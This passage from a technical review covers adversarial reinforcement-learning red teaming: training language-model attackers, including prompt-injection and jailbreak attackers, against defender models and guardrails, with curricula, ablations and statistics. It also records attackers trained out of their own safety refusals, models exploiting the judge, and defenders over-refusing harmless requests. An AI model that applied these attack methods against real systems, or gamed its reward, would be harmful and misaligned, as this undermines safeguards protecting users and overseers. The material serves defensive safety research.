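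The two frozen-reference measurements are the first row and first column of the table. In this example, the first row is enough to reveal the relapse. In a longer run, a fourth defender might resist A1 but become vulnerable to A2 again, and the developer would need the other rows to detect this.

Cross-play tables come from research on evolving robots, and Simione and Nolfi trace them to two earlier methods. One tests each generation against opponents from earlier generations, and the other, the master tournament, adds opponents from later generations. Simione and Nolfi call improvement against past opponents "historical progress" and improvement against all possible opponents "global progress". A cross-play table from one training run is weak evidence of global progress, because every attacker in it shares the same history. Simione and Nolfi therefore also tested their robots against opponents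 evolved in separate experiments. The equivalent in red teaming is to test the target model against human attackers or an attacker from another run.

Man and colleagues tested four attackers against five versions of a guardrail, a model that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes. They updated both sides by revising written guidance, without changing the models' weights. Averaged over all attackers, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% against the original guardrail to 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two. Two more updates did not lower it further. No attacker was best against every guardrail, and the last attacker was strongest only against the last guardrail. The researchers deployed the version from the second update instead of the latest one, which was slightly weaker. The deployed version had the lowest average and worst-case attack success rates, and with it the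 agent completed 86% of harmless tasks when no attacker was present.

These results come from the same 65 pairs of tasks used for training, so they describe the course of training better than they predict performance elsewhere. OpenAI has compared saved attackers and defenders in a similar way.

The number of attacks grows with the square of the number of rounds. Twelve rounds give 144 cells, or 14,400 attacks at 100 per cell. The old cells remain usable as long as the goals, the number of attempts and the judge stay the same. A developer who can't run the whole table can save every third or fourth checkpoint.

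### Choosing a target band

Holding the attacker's success rate within a target band can keep pressure from becoming too weak or too strong. The main support for any such band comes from calculating how often groups are informative. For at least 90% of groups to be informative, the success rate on each goal must be between about 25% and 75% with groups of 8, 13% and 87% with groups of 16, and 3.5% and 96.5% with groups of 64. A band therefore makes sense only for a stated group size.

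The band is also a guide to efficiency, and attackers can learn outside it. Tava's attackers began well below the band for groups of 16 and still improved. Neither Tava nor Man and colleagues tested one band against another, so there is little reason to defend an exact figure such as 30% or 50%. Since the purpose is to keep the learning signal, setting a minimum share of informative groups and using the success rate to interpret that share would be more direct.

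A success-rate band that suited an easy target may be impossible to reach on a harder one. OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker trained with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a leading model, averaged a success rate below 4% against GPT-5.6 in one test of indirect prompt injection. A minimum of 13% would be more than three times that average. At a 4% success rate, groups of 57 attempts would restore the 90% share of informative groups, if the goals were equally hard.

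Trying to force the rate back into the old band can leave the defender's remaining weaknesses untested. An automatic controller could reach the target by replacing hard goals with easy ones or by accepting attacks that stretch the rules, and the log would still show healthy pressure. A better approach is to run several saved attackers against each new defender, with a generous number of attempts, to find out what rate is achievable before setting the band. If even the best attacker falls short of the old band, the band needs to be lower or the group size larger.

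### Sampling error

Sampling error makes it uncertain whether the rate is inside the band. For a rate p measured on n independent attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Five successes in 100 attempts give an estimate of 5% with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11% by Wilson's method, which suits small counts. About 30% of groups of 16 would be informative at the lower end of that interval, and about 85% at the upper end.

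Random variation limits how quickly a developer can sensibly adjust the attacker's settings. If the true success rate stays at exactly 5%, about one round in four will still produce two or fewer successes in 100 attempts, or eight or more. A controller that responds to each reading will keep strengthening and weakening the attacker in response to chance, and these changes will make the true rate vary too. To detect a fall from 5% to 2.5% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 900 independent attempts in each round.

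Repeated attempts at one goal are not independent, because some goals are easier than others. Tava tests 26 goals with eight attacks each, 208 in all. If outcomes on the same goal had a correlation of 0.5, those attacks would estimate the average only as precisely as 46 independent ones. Tava therefore resamples whole goals, each with its eight attacks, when calculating intervals for variety. Keeping the same goals in every round also helps, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out when rounds are compared.

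Small samples affect the other measurements too. Tava allows over-refusal to rise by at most five percentage points and measures it on 56 harmless requests, so two extra refusals stay within the limit and three exceed it. In Man and colleagues' table, one pair of tasks changes the attacker's success rate by about 1.5 points. That rate rose by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 points against the current guardrail after the last three attacker updates, so the first and third gains each amount to a single pair.

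Training supplies some of the missing data. Each of Tava's attacker updates uses 1,536 attacks on the current defender that the judge has already scored, so their success rate can be logged without running more attacks. That rate covers only the training goals, though, and can't replace tests against frozen references. Another option is to act only on a persistent change. Tava's rules stop a run if more than 20% of attacks are invalid in three training attempts in a row, or if success within eight attempts reaches 50% and later stays at or below 10% for four checkpoints in a row. Such rules rarely stop a run because of chance variation, but they let a run that has collapsed continue for several more updates.

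## Setting the starting strengths and the update schedule

A developer sets much of the adversarial pressure before the first round. The main choices are how strong the attacker is at the start, whether it shares weights with the defender, when each side trains, and which version of each model generates the training data.

### The gap in capability

An attacker's initial success rate depends heavily on how capable it is compared with the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, using jailbreaks that imitate human red teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The paper derives a curve that predicts success against a given target from the capability gap. Success also correlated with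 the attacker's scores on social science questions, perhaps because attacking a model draws on skills such as persuasion.

The curve can help a developer choose a starting model, but training can raise an attacker's success rate far above its initial level. In single-prompt attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 16% of the goals in AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. After Bullwinkel and colleagues trained it against GPT-4.1, it succeeded on 73%.

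The success rate of a second attacker, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 0% to 79%, even though a group of attempts that all fail gives no signal about what succeeds. The main obstacle was the attacker's own safety training, which led it to recognise the task as adversarial and decide against attempting it. The researchers also rewarded private reasoning that stayed committed to the attack, and the model stopped backing out after about ten steps. Such a reward would help less if the attacker were already trying and the target were blocking every attempt.

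Removing an attacker's refusals isn't enough to make it effective. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 23.3% of AdvBench goals in its ordinary form and 22.5% after training that removed its refusals. After AdvGRPO's attacker training, it succeeded on 79.1%. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to be unsafe succeeded on only 2.5%, less than the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, so general capability is an unreliable guide to attack strength when models have had different training.

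### Giving the attacker a head start

AdvGRPO trains only the attacker for 200 steps against GPT-4.1 before pairing it with the defender, an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. The defender would otherwise dominate because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues explain, deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones.

The attacker and defender then take turns training for ten steps each, up to 500 steps in total. Each defender batch is half attacks and half harmless requests. The attacker's reward weights prompt quality half as much as attack success. The KL coefficient β is 0.1 for the attacker and 0.05 for the defender, so the defender can move further from its starting point.

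The researchers changed one part of the recipe at a time to find out which parts matter, and trained each version with three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the attack success rate (%) on four sets of harmful prompts.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
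| No head start for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |
| Rewards summed before normalisation | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
| Turns of one step instead of ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |

Without the head start, all four rates rose. The largest rise, 10 points on WildJailbreak, is also among the least certain, because with three runs per version its standard error is about 10 points. The smaller rise on HarmBench is clearer, at about two standard errors. The spread of 16.9 points suggests that the result depends much more on the random seed without a head start. General knowledge and compliance with harmless requests barely changed in any version.

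In the main runs, rewards fluctuated until about step 500, but these ablations stopped at step 300. Stopping early doesn't seem to have hurt the full recipe, whose averages are close to those of the best main run. But an attacker without a head start may still have been catching up, so the comparison could overstate the lasting benefit of the head start.

Training against a larger attacker also seems to make the defender more robust. The defender trained against Qwen2.5-14B failed on 21.2% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 31.7% for the one trained against Qwen2.5-7B. On HarmBench, the rates were 4.7% and 8.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and changing the seed alone typically moves the WildJailbreak rate by about five points. However, the defender trained against the larger attacker complied with 88.8% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 95.6% for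 the other.

In *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead warm up the attacker against a weaker version of the defender, using models that accept images as well as text. The defender first gets brief supervised training in refusing, because GRPO can't reinforce refusals that the model almost never produces. The attacker is trained with GRPO. For its first few steps it faces the defender from before the supervised training, and then it faces the version that has learned to refuse.

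After three rounds, success on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful image-and-text requests, had fallen from 67% to 3%. When Dai and colleagues removed both warm-ups but kept the total number of training steps the same, three rounds lowered success only to 42%, about the same as the 43% reached after the brief supervised stage alone. Because they removed both warm-ups together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's warm-up.

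Supervised examples are another way to prepare the attacker. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) used them in *MAGIC* because an ordinary Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful requests. They collected 8,800 adversarial prompts covering 20 rewriting strategies and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the reasoning behind each prompt. They also included 20,000 harmless requests that another model had rewritten to look like attacks. During later reinforcement learning, the attacker began to combine strategies, such as role-play with translation. The researchers caution that the attacker's exploration remains highly sensitive to the supervised examples and to its model capacity.

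In MAGIC's ablation, a defender trained against an attacker without the supervised start failed on 8.0% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 19.8% under the full method. This seems to contradict AdvGRPO's ablation, but the defender also complied with only 87.6% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, compared with 96.8% under the full method, so its lower failure rate may reflect a greater tendency to refuse anything suspicious.

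The two systems treat harmless requests differently, which may explain the conflict. MAGIC's attacker disguises them as attacks, so a better attacker also gives the defender harder practice in recognising what is safe. In AdvGRPO, harmless requests reach the defender unchanged, so a stronger attacker makes only the harmful requests harder to handle. This explanation would also fit the lower compliance of the defender trained against the 14B attacker.

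AdvGame offers some support for this explanation. Its attacker also rewrites harmless requests, and compliance with such requests fell from 98.8% to 69.9% for a Llama defender but only from 100% to 94.4% for a Qwen defender. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to produce the harder harmless examples. A developer who strengthens the attacker should therefore check whether the harmless requests have also become harder.

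### One model or two

A single model that plays both roles needs less memory than two separate models, but training one role can interfere with the other. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, analyse this for a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's reward r. If y_A is the attack and y_D the reply, the combined update to the shared weights is the average over exchanges of

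r · [∇ log π(y_D | y_A) − ∇ log π(y_A)]

where ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make a text more likely. When the defender resists, r is positive, so the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, r is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. With two models, each term changes only the model that wrote the text. With one, both terms change the same weights.

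A small defender update of size η changes the attacker's expected reward by approximately

η ⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩

where J_A and J_D are the two roles' expected rewards and the brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other. If they oppose each other, improving the defender weakens the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the shared model then learns to avoid attacks it already resists, when it should be finding stronger ones. The formula shows how interference can arise, but not how large it is. The model receives different instructions in each role, so the two gradients might overlap very little.

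Their own system freezes a base model and gives each role a separate adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the larger setting they tried added 250 million parameters, less than 2% of the total. A full training run took five hours on three graphics processors. AdvGRPO also uses adapters to train its attacker and defender.

Attackers trained with separate adapters were stronger than Self-RedTeam's shared-weight attackers. Against the same untrained models, they succeeded on 35% of 100 harmful requests with a 3B model and 24% with a 7B model, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. When each method's attacker faced the other's defender, the separate-adapter attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while the shared-weight attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes.

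However, stronger attackers did not always lead to safer defenders. With the 3B model, the separate-adapter defender did better on all seven harmful-request measures. With the 7B model, each defender led on three and they tied on one. With the 14B model, the shared-weight defender led on five of the seven. Its failure rate on WildJailbreak was 66%, compared with 71% for the separate-adapter defender.

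The comparison also changes two things at once, because Self-RedTeam updates all of the model's weights, while the adapter system updates only a small set of added weights. This could explain why the 3B model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% under Self-RedTeam but only to 73.8% with adapters. Some adapter runs collapsed into nonsense, such as a string of exclamation marks, and larger models needed careful tuning to avoid this.

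Paulus and colleagues provide another partial test of separating the attacker and defender. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam uses GRPO but trains two separate models and doesn't make the attacker's reward the exact reverse of the defender's. With Qwen2.5-7B, its defender failed on 22.3% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. With Llama 3.1 8B, it failed on 1.5%, compared with 11.5% for Self-RedTeam, but it complied with only 46% of harmless requests resembling jailbreaks, compared with 73% for Self-RedTeam. Because the two methods also use different rewards, this comparison can't isolate the effect of separation either.

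The safety results support using separate weights for the attacker and defender in small models, but are less clear for larger ones. At any size, separate weights also keep the attacker's training out of the released defender. Adapters achieve this separation with little overhead, as long as training stays stable.

### When each side trains

The systems differ widely in how long one side trains before the other responds. AdvGame updates both at every step, AdvGRPO switches every ten steps, and SecTOW trains the attacker for a whole phase before using its attacks to train the defender. MAGIC also alternates, freezing the attacker so that the defender can approach its best response to a fixed set of tactics, then freezing the defender so that the attacker can look for attacks that still work.

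Short turns give each side little time to exploit a frozen opponent's particular flaws, but long turns provide a steadier target. AdvGRPO compared one-step and ten-step turns and found little difference on WildJailbreak and a five-point difference on DAN, which is only about one standard error. It did not test turns of hundreds of steps. Paulus and colleagues expected simultaneous updates to be more efficient and stable than alternation, but their ablations did not include an alternating version.

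When phases are long, the rule for ending them can matter a great deal. Dai and colleagues stop training when the variety of the attacker's queries has fallen by 10% from its initial level, or when the defender refuses 5% of harmless requests. The final attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench was 3% with the first check and 37% without it. Without that check, the attacker kept earning high rewards with repetitive queries that did little to improve the defender. Without the second check, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 13.3% on a general knowledge test.

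SecTOW also filters the attacks before the defender trains on them. It tries each attack several times on the current defender and keeps only those that succeed at least half the time, so the defender starts each phase with attacks it often fails to resist. The attacks get easier to resist as the defender learns, and the system doesn't replace them until the next round.

The attacker may not need to keep learning. In AdvGame, an attacker that learned only the required output format still produced a fairly robust defender. The defender's failure rate on HarmBench was 5.1%, compared with 4.7% when the attacker kept learning, but the gap was larger on WildJailbreak, at 16.6% compared with 8.5%.

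In MAGIC, the defender trained against a frozen attacker that had already learned from the supervised examples had a lower failure rate on WildJailbreak than the one trained against an attacker that kept learning (12.7% compared with 19.8%). But that defender complied with only 81% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 95% for the other, and also did worse on a test of general helpfulness. A learning attacker thus improved resistance in AdvGame and reduced over-refusal in MAGIC.

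### Which version generates the data

The model that writes the training examples can be different from the one being updated. AdvGame keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of each model's weights, which changes more smoothly than the latest weights. The averaged attacker writes the prompts, the averaged defender writes the replies, and the judge's preferences are used to update the current models. After training, the developer keeps the averaged versions.

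The average at step t + 1 is

average_{t+1} = (1 − γ) · average_t + γ · current weights

Paulus and colleagues set γ, which they call a decay rate, to 0.95. A decay rate of 0.95 normally means each update keeps 95% of the old average, so the average blends roughly the last 20 steps. But the printed formula gives the newest weights 95%, so the average would barely lag behind them. In their tests, small changes to the rate made little difference, but removing the average had a large effect.

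The table shows AdvGame's attack success rates (%) for a Qwen2.5-7B defender when the researchers changed one part at a time.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, with DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

In AdvGame's ablations, removing the average did the most damage, followed by replacing pairwise comparisons with separate scores. Both changes mattered more than whether the attacker kept learning. With separate scores, training rewards looked better than with comparisons but the finished defender was worse, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit the judge. None of the ablations restores the zero-sum reward, so it isn't clear how much AdvGame gains from preventing the attacker from winning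 by provoking gibberish.

AdvGame also makes the attacker compete against a slightly improved defender. The defender writes two replies to each prompt, and the judge picks the better one by the defender's own standard. The judge then compares the attacker's two prompts using only those better replies. An attack must work even when the defender does relatively well, which makes the attacker's task harder without changing the defender's weights. Training this way produced a slightly better defender.

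Generating training data with averaged models helped DPO but harmed GRPO. In AdvGame's GRPO version, it raised attack success from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. DPO can learn from a preferred and a rejected text regardless of which model wrote them, but GRPO uses the current model's own attempts to estimate how to improve it. That estimate gets worse as the model generating the data differs more from the one being trained. AdvGRPO therefore collects new exchanges after every two updates on a batch.

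### Conflicting results on GRPO's stability

Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable even when the current models generated the data. Rewards fluctuated sharply, and the defender's reward on validation prompts declined. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose system differs in several ways, report stable training with GRPO in every version they tried.

| | AdvGame's GRPO version | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|
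| Attacker at the start | Ordinary Qwen2.5-7B | Already trained against GPT-4.1 |
| Updates | Both sides at every step | One side at a time, for ten steps |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
| Attacker's reward | A single score | Separate scores for the reply and the prompt |
| Harmless requests | Rewritten to provoke refusals | Unchanged |

AdvGRPO remained stable when the researchers made any one of three changes: removing the attacker's head start, switching sides after every step, or combining the rewards before normalising them. None of the three original design choices is therefore necessary for stability on its own, though they may be able to substitute for one another. The judge, the treatment of harmless requests and the general tuning remain possible causes. Paulus and colleagues accept that better tuning or reward design might make GRPO work in their system.

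The two teams also judge stability differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues call a run stable when the defender stays helpful on harmless requests, and their rewards also fluctuated for much of training. Without the head start, AdvGRPO's results varied by 17 points between seeds, so by a stricter standard it isn't very stable either.

The trained defenders differ less than the descriptions of their training suggest. The teams' absolute failure rates aren't comparable, because the same Qwen2.5-7B model, before adversarial training, failed on 18.8% of HarmBench attacks in Microsoft's evaluation and 31.6% in Meta's. Relative to each team's own starting point, AdvGRPO with a 7B attacker cut failures by 57% on HarmBench and 63% on WildJailbreak. AdvGame's GRPO version, described as unstable, cut them by 53% and 68%, and its DPO version cut them by 85% and 88%.

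## Choosing tasks and targets of useful difficulty

Even when the attacker and defender are well matched, some attack goals are much harder than others, and the difficulty of each goal changes as both sides learn. An adaptive curriculum uses the learner's latest results to choose what it trains on next. In red teaming, the curriculum can choose among attack goals, scenarios (such as the task an agent is doing when it reads an injected instruction), or targets.

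### The learnability score

An attacker learns little from a goal that it always achieves or never achieves. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, who trained agents to navigate mazes and simulated rooms, therefore score each task by its learnability,

p(1 − p)

where p is the learner's current success rate. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the variance of the reward. The average reward is p, so a success lies 1 − p above the average and a failure lies p below it. Weighting the squared distances by how often each outcome occurs gives

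p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The score is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0475 at p = 0.05, and 0 at p = 0. Rutherford and colleagues also interpret it as expected improvement, meaning the chance of a success to learn from multiplied by the room left to improve.

The learnability score is half the probability that two attempts will have different results, so it ranks goals in the same order as the informative-group formula does for groups of two. Larger groups are more likely to be informative on hard goals. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the score drops by 81%, but the share of informative groups of 16 drops much less. A developer who uses large groups could rank goals by that share instead.

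By default, the algorithm in *No Regrets* tests the current agent on 5,000 random tasks and keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. It draws half of each training batch from those 1,000 and half at random, and repeats the test after 50 updates. In the table, the same step keeps the two highest-scoring of an attacker's five goals and fills a batch of 20 groups.

| Goal | Successes in 20 attempts | p | p(1 − p) | Groups in the batch |
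|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 7 |
| E | 19 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 2 |

Goals C and D share ten of the 20 groups in the batch, and the other ten are spread evenly over all five goals. If the estimates are right, about 15 of the 20 groups will be informative with eight attempts per group. An even split of four groups per goal would give about 10.

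The estimates take 100 attempts, and the batch itself takes 160. Rutherford and colleagues could use such tests because their simulators run thousands of attempts in parallel. Each attempt takes more resources in red teaming, so the developer has to reuse each set of estimates for many batches or estimate p from the training attempts.

In the single-robot experiments, all methods did about equally well on average across random levels, but selection by learnability did better when each method was judged on its own hardest levels. It also beat random selection and earlier curricula when several robots shared a room. These are controlled comparisons, but none involves a language model or an opponent that learns to resist.

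### Comparing two learners

A curriculum that looked only for failure would choose impossible tasks. When Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) rewarded a maze generator for making an agent fail, it built mazes with unreachable exits (*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*).

PAIRED instead rewards the maze generator for regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the learner's own. Since the best result is usually unknown, PAIRED trains a second agent alongside the learner. Both try each maze several times, and the generator's reward is the second agent's best score minus the learner's average score. An impossible maze earns no reward because both agents fail, so the generator has to find mazes that the second agent can solve and the learner can't yet.

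Regret favours the hardest tasks that are still possible, while learnability favours those the learner achieves about half the time. If a perfect learner would always succeed, a task with p = 0.05 has a regret of 0.95, close to the maximum, but a learnability of only 0.0475.

Later methods dropped the second agent and estimated regret from the learner's own predictions of its reward. Rutherford and colleagues found that one common estimate had no correlation with learnability and another had only a weak one, so both often selected levels the agent had already mastered. True regret did much better than either estimate. Ranking only solvable levels by 1 − p matched the results of selecting by learnability, but the same ranking did badly when impossible levels were included.

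*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that even true regret can stay high on a task with nothing left to learn, because of chance or hidden information. Learnability has the same problem, since a task that comes down to a coin flip will always score 0.25. Researchers still use both approaches. *TRACED* (2025) tries to approximate regret better, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects tasks by learnability.

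By analogy, the second learner in red teaming could be another attacker, such as a checkpoint from an earlier round. If it succeeds on a goal where the current attacker fails, that goal is possible against the current defender. If both attackers fail, regret is zero, which doesn't distinguish an impossible goal from one for which neither has found the right approach.

### Choosing the next target

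Yin, Jin and colleagues keep the goals fixed and vary the target. They freeze the current attacker, test it on the training tasks against each candidate target, and next train it against the most robust target on which it has any success. If it has any success against the final target, it moves straight to that one. The procedure stops if the attacker has no success against any candidate.

The evidence for testing first is the ablation in which an attacker that skipped the intermediate target, GPT-5.6-Luna, learned almost nothing against GPT-5.6-Terra. However, "any success" is a loose criterion because it depends on the number of attempts. A target would pass with one success in 1,800 attempts, but at that rate fewer than 1% of groups of ten attempts would be informative if all tasks were equally hard.

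After training on the harder target, GPT-5.6-Terra, the attacker also improved against the previous one, GPT-5.6-Luna, breaking 93.8% of test cases within ten attempts, up from 87.5%. It was also a useful starting point for other targets. It broke 35.5% of cases against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 before any training on that model and 82.3% afterwards.

A developer who can change the target's weights can also make easier targets. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning the target on harmful data to produce three weakened versions, then training the attacker on them from weakest to strongest. Weakened copies may resemble the final target more closely than unrelated models do, which could help tactics transfer. But fine-tuning can remove the defences the attacker needs to learn to overcome.

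### Scoring an attack on two targets at once

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which trains a prompt-injection attacker against an easier and a harder target together. An attack that works only on the easier target still receives some reward. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this method with eight attempts per group, giving the main target a weight of 3 and a weaker Llama model a weight of 1.

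If three of the eight attacks work on the easier target and none work on the harder one, the rewards are three 1s and five 0s. GRPO gives the three successes an advantage of about +1.3 and the failures about −0.8. The attacker would get the same advantages from training on the easier target alone, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. If one of those three attacks also works on the harder target, its reward is 4 and its advantage is about +2.5, while the advantage of the other two drops to about +0.2, so the harder target dominates the update.

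The 3:1 weighting therefore has no effect until the attacker succeeds against the harder target at least once. Before that, the method helps only if tactics that work on the easier target also lead towards success on the harder one. This help is temporary, because once the attacker succeeds 99% of the time on the easier target, only 8% of groups of eight contain a failure.

This may explain RL-Hammer's mixed results. On the InjecAgent benchmark, it succeeded in 86% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano, compared with 11% for standard GRPO. But when Yin, Jin and colleagues paired an undefended Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, the attacker never succeeded against either OpenAI model. RL-Hammer also differs from standard GRPO in other ways, such as having no KL penalty, so the 75-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the second target.

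The choice of easier target also affects comparisons between defences. *Heads of Security* (2026) trained RL-Hammer attackers against models at different levels of reasoning effort, but cautions that the results don't isolate the effect of reasoning effort because some runs used different easier targets. A developer who uses this method to compare rounds should keep the easier target fixed, or at least log the attacker's success on each target separately.

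### Hardening the target against known attacks

When an attacker's existing attacks often succeed, it gains little extra reward by searching for new ones. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) address this by periodically fine-tuning the target to refuse the attacks collected so far, which removes the reward for repeating them. They then reset the attacker to its original weights and restart the search. At the end, they train the final attacker and defender on the attacks from all rounds.

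The experiments used an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters and targets with 1.5 to 7 billion. Most relied on a GFlowNet, a training method meant to produce prompts in proportion to their reward instead of converging on the best one. Even so, the ordinary GFlowNet attacker concentrated on a few kinds of harm. With periodic hardening, the variety of attacks kept rising for about five rounds and then levelled off. The hardening added 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training.

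Yun and colleagues compared *Active Attacks* with an ordinary GFlowNet attacker by hardening a separate copy of the target on each one's prompts. On the smallest target, 31% of the *Active Attacks* prompts worked against the copy hardened on GFlowNet prompts, while 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts worked against the copy hardened on *Active Attacks* prompts. The reported 400-fold gain is the ratio between these two rates, not an increase in one attacker's success rate. The 31% has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across three runs, though the averages on the other three targets were similar, at 24% to 31%.

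The *Active Attacks* version produced better training data for the defender than the ordinary attacker did, but ranking the two by success on the original targets would have put it second. Averaged over the four targets, it succeeded 89% of the time and the ordinary attacker 97%.

These comparisons support the whole procedure, but they don't separate the effect of hardening the target from that of resetting the attacker. The reset seems to conflict with the work on GPT-5.6, where keeping the attacker's earlier training was essential. The targets probably explain the difference. A fresh attacker can quickly find new failures in a small model, so the main problem is repetition. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, a fresh attacker finds nothing, and a reset would discard the skills behind the trained attacker's few successes.

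### Replaying past failures

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety Self-Play, a system that stores cases that went badly and returns to them. One model plays both attacker and defender. A judge scores each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the system converts the score into an attacker reward between 0 and 1. The defender's reward is one minus the attacker's. The system stores the goal in one pool if the attacker's reward is below 0.5, and the attack in another if the defender's reward is below 0.5.

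To choose what to replay, the system uses an upper confidence bound (UCB), a rule that adds a bonus for options it has tried less often. The priority of a case is

(1 − r) + c · √(ln N / (n + 1))

where r is its latest reward, n is the number of times the system has replayed it, and c is √2. The paper defines N as the number of cases in the pool in one place and as the total number of replays in another. After each replay, the new reward replaces the old one, and the case leaves the pool if the reward has reached 0.5.

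The pools settled at about 80 cases each. With N = 80, the bonus is 2.96 for a case the system has never replayed, 2.09 after one replay and 1.71 after two. If r comes from a single judge score, it can only be 0 or 0.25 for a case in the pool, so the first term is 1 or 0.75. A case with no replays then always outranks a case with one, which always outranks a case with two. Early on, the rule therefore ranks cases mainly by replay count, and reward decides only between cases with equal counts.

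Wang and colleagues ablated the parts of the system on four defenders. The table shows attack success rates (%), averaged here over the six attack methods they used.

| Defender | No replay | Replay chosen uniformly | Replay chosen by UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 3 8B | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 9.4 | 8.4 | 6.5 |

Replay helped all four defenders. UCB did better than uniform choice on average, but uniform choice did better in four of the 24 individual comparisons, three of them on Mistral. Self-play without replay had already produced most of the improvement, since the same attacks succeeded 78% of the time on the original Qwen model. The full system's results are not entirely consistent, because one attack on Vicuna has a success rate of 5.1% in the main results and 10.1% in the ablation.

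Since the formula depends heavily on visit counts, UCB may have helped mainly by replaying new failures promptly. A version with only the visit bonus would test this. The ablation also leaves out over-refusal, so it can't show whether extra practice on attacks made the defenders refuse more harmless requests.

Favouring low rewards makes more sense for the defender than for the attacker. A defender can in principle refuse any harmful request, so no attack in its pool is impossible to resist. The attacker's pool may contain impossible goals, which never leave because their reward never rises. In *No Regrets*, ranking levels by failure alone worked badly when some of them were unsolvable.

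### Estimates that go out of date

Every defender update changes the success rates the curriculum relies on. If an update divides the odds of success on each of the five goals in the earlier example by 19, goal E falls from 0.95 to 0.5, D from 0.5 to 0.05, C from 0.3 to 0.02, and B from 0.05 to 0.003. Goal E, which was too easy to be worth selecting, is now the most useful. C and D have become hard but still receive most of the batch.

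| Choice of goals after the update | Informative groups out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Old estimates | 5.5 |
| Same number of groups for every goal | 6.1 |
| New estimates | 9.7 |

An out-of-date curriculum can therefore be worse than none. Choosing half the batch at random limits the harm, because E still gets two groups. If the old estimates determined the whole batch, C and D would get ten groups each, and only about five of the 20 would be informative.

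The systems differ in how exposed they are to this problem. Yin, Jin and colleagues test the attacker just before each stage and then train it against a frozen target, so only the attacker's learning can make the test out of date. Safety Self-Play updates a case's reward only when it replays the case, but its bonus for rarely visited cases ensures that they are eventually replayed. In a system such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, where several defenders learn at once, a developer would need separate estimates for each defender.

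Training attempts update the difficulty estimates without extra runs, but only for the goals the curriculum selects. A developer could reserve part of every batch for the goals it leaves out and discard older results after each block of defender training. None of these red-teaming studies compares different refresh rates, so how much of each batch to reserve is an open question.

### Goals with no successes

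A goal with no successes has a learnability of zero, so the curriculum selects it only by chance. But a lack of success is weak evidence that a goal is impossible. Twenty straight failures are compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate of up to 14%. In the five-goal example, B has a true success rate of 0.05, so it would fail all 20 attempts more than a third of the time and look exactly like A.

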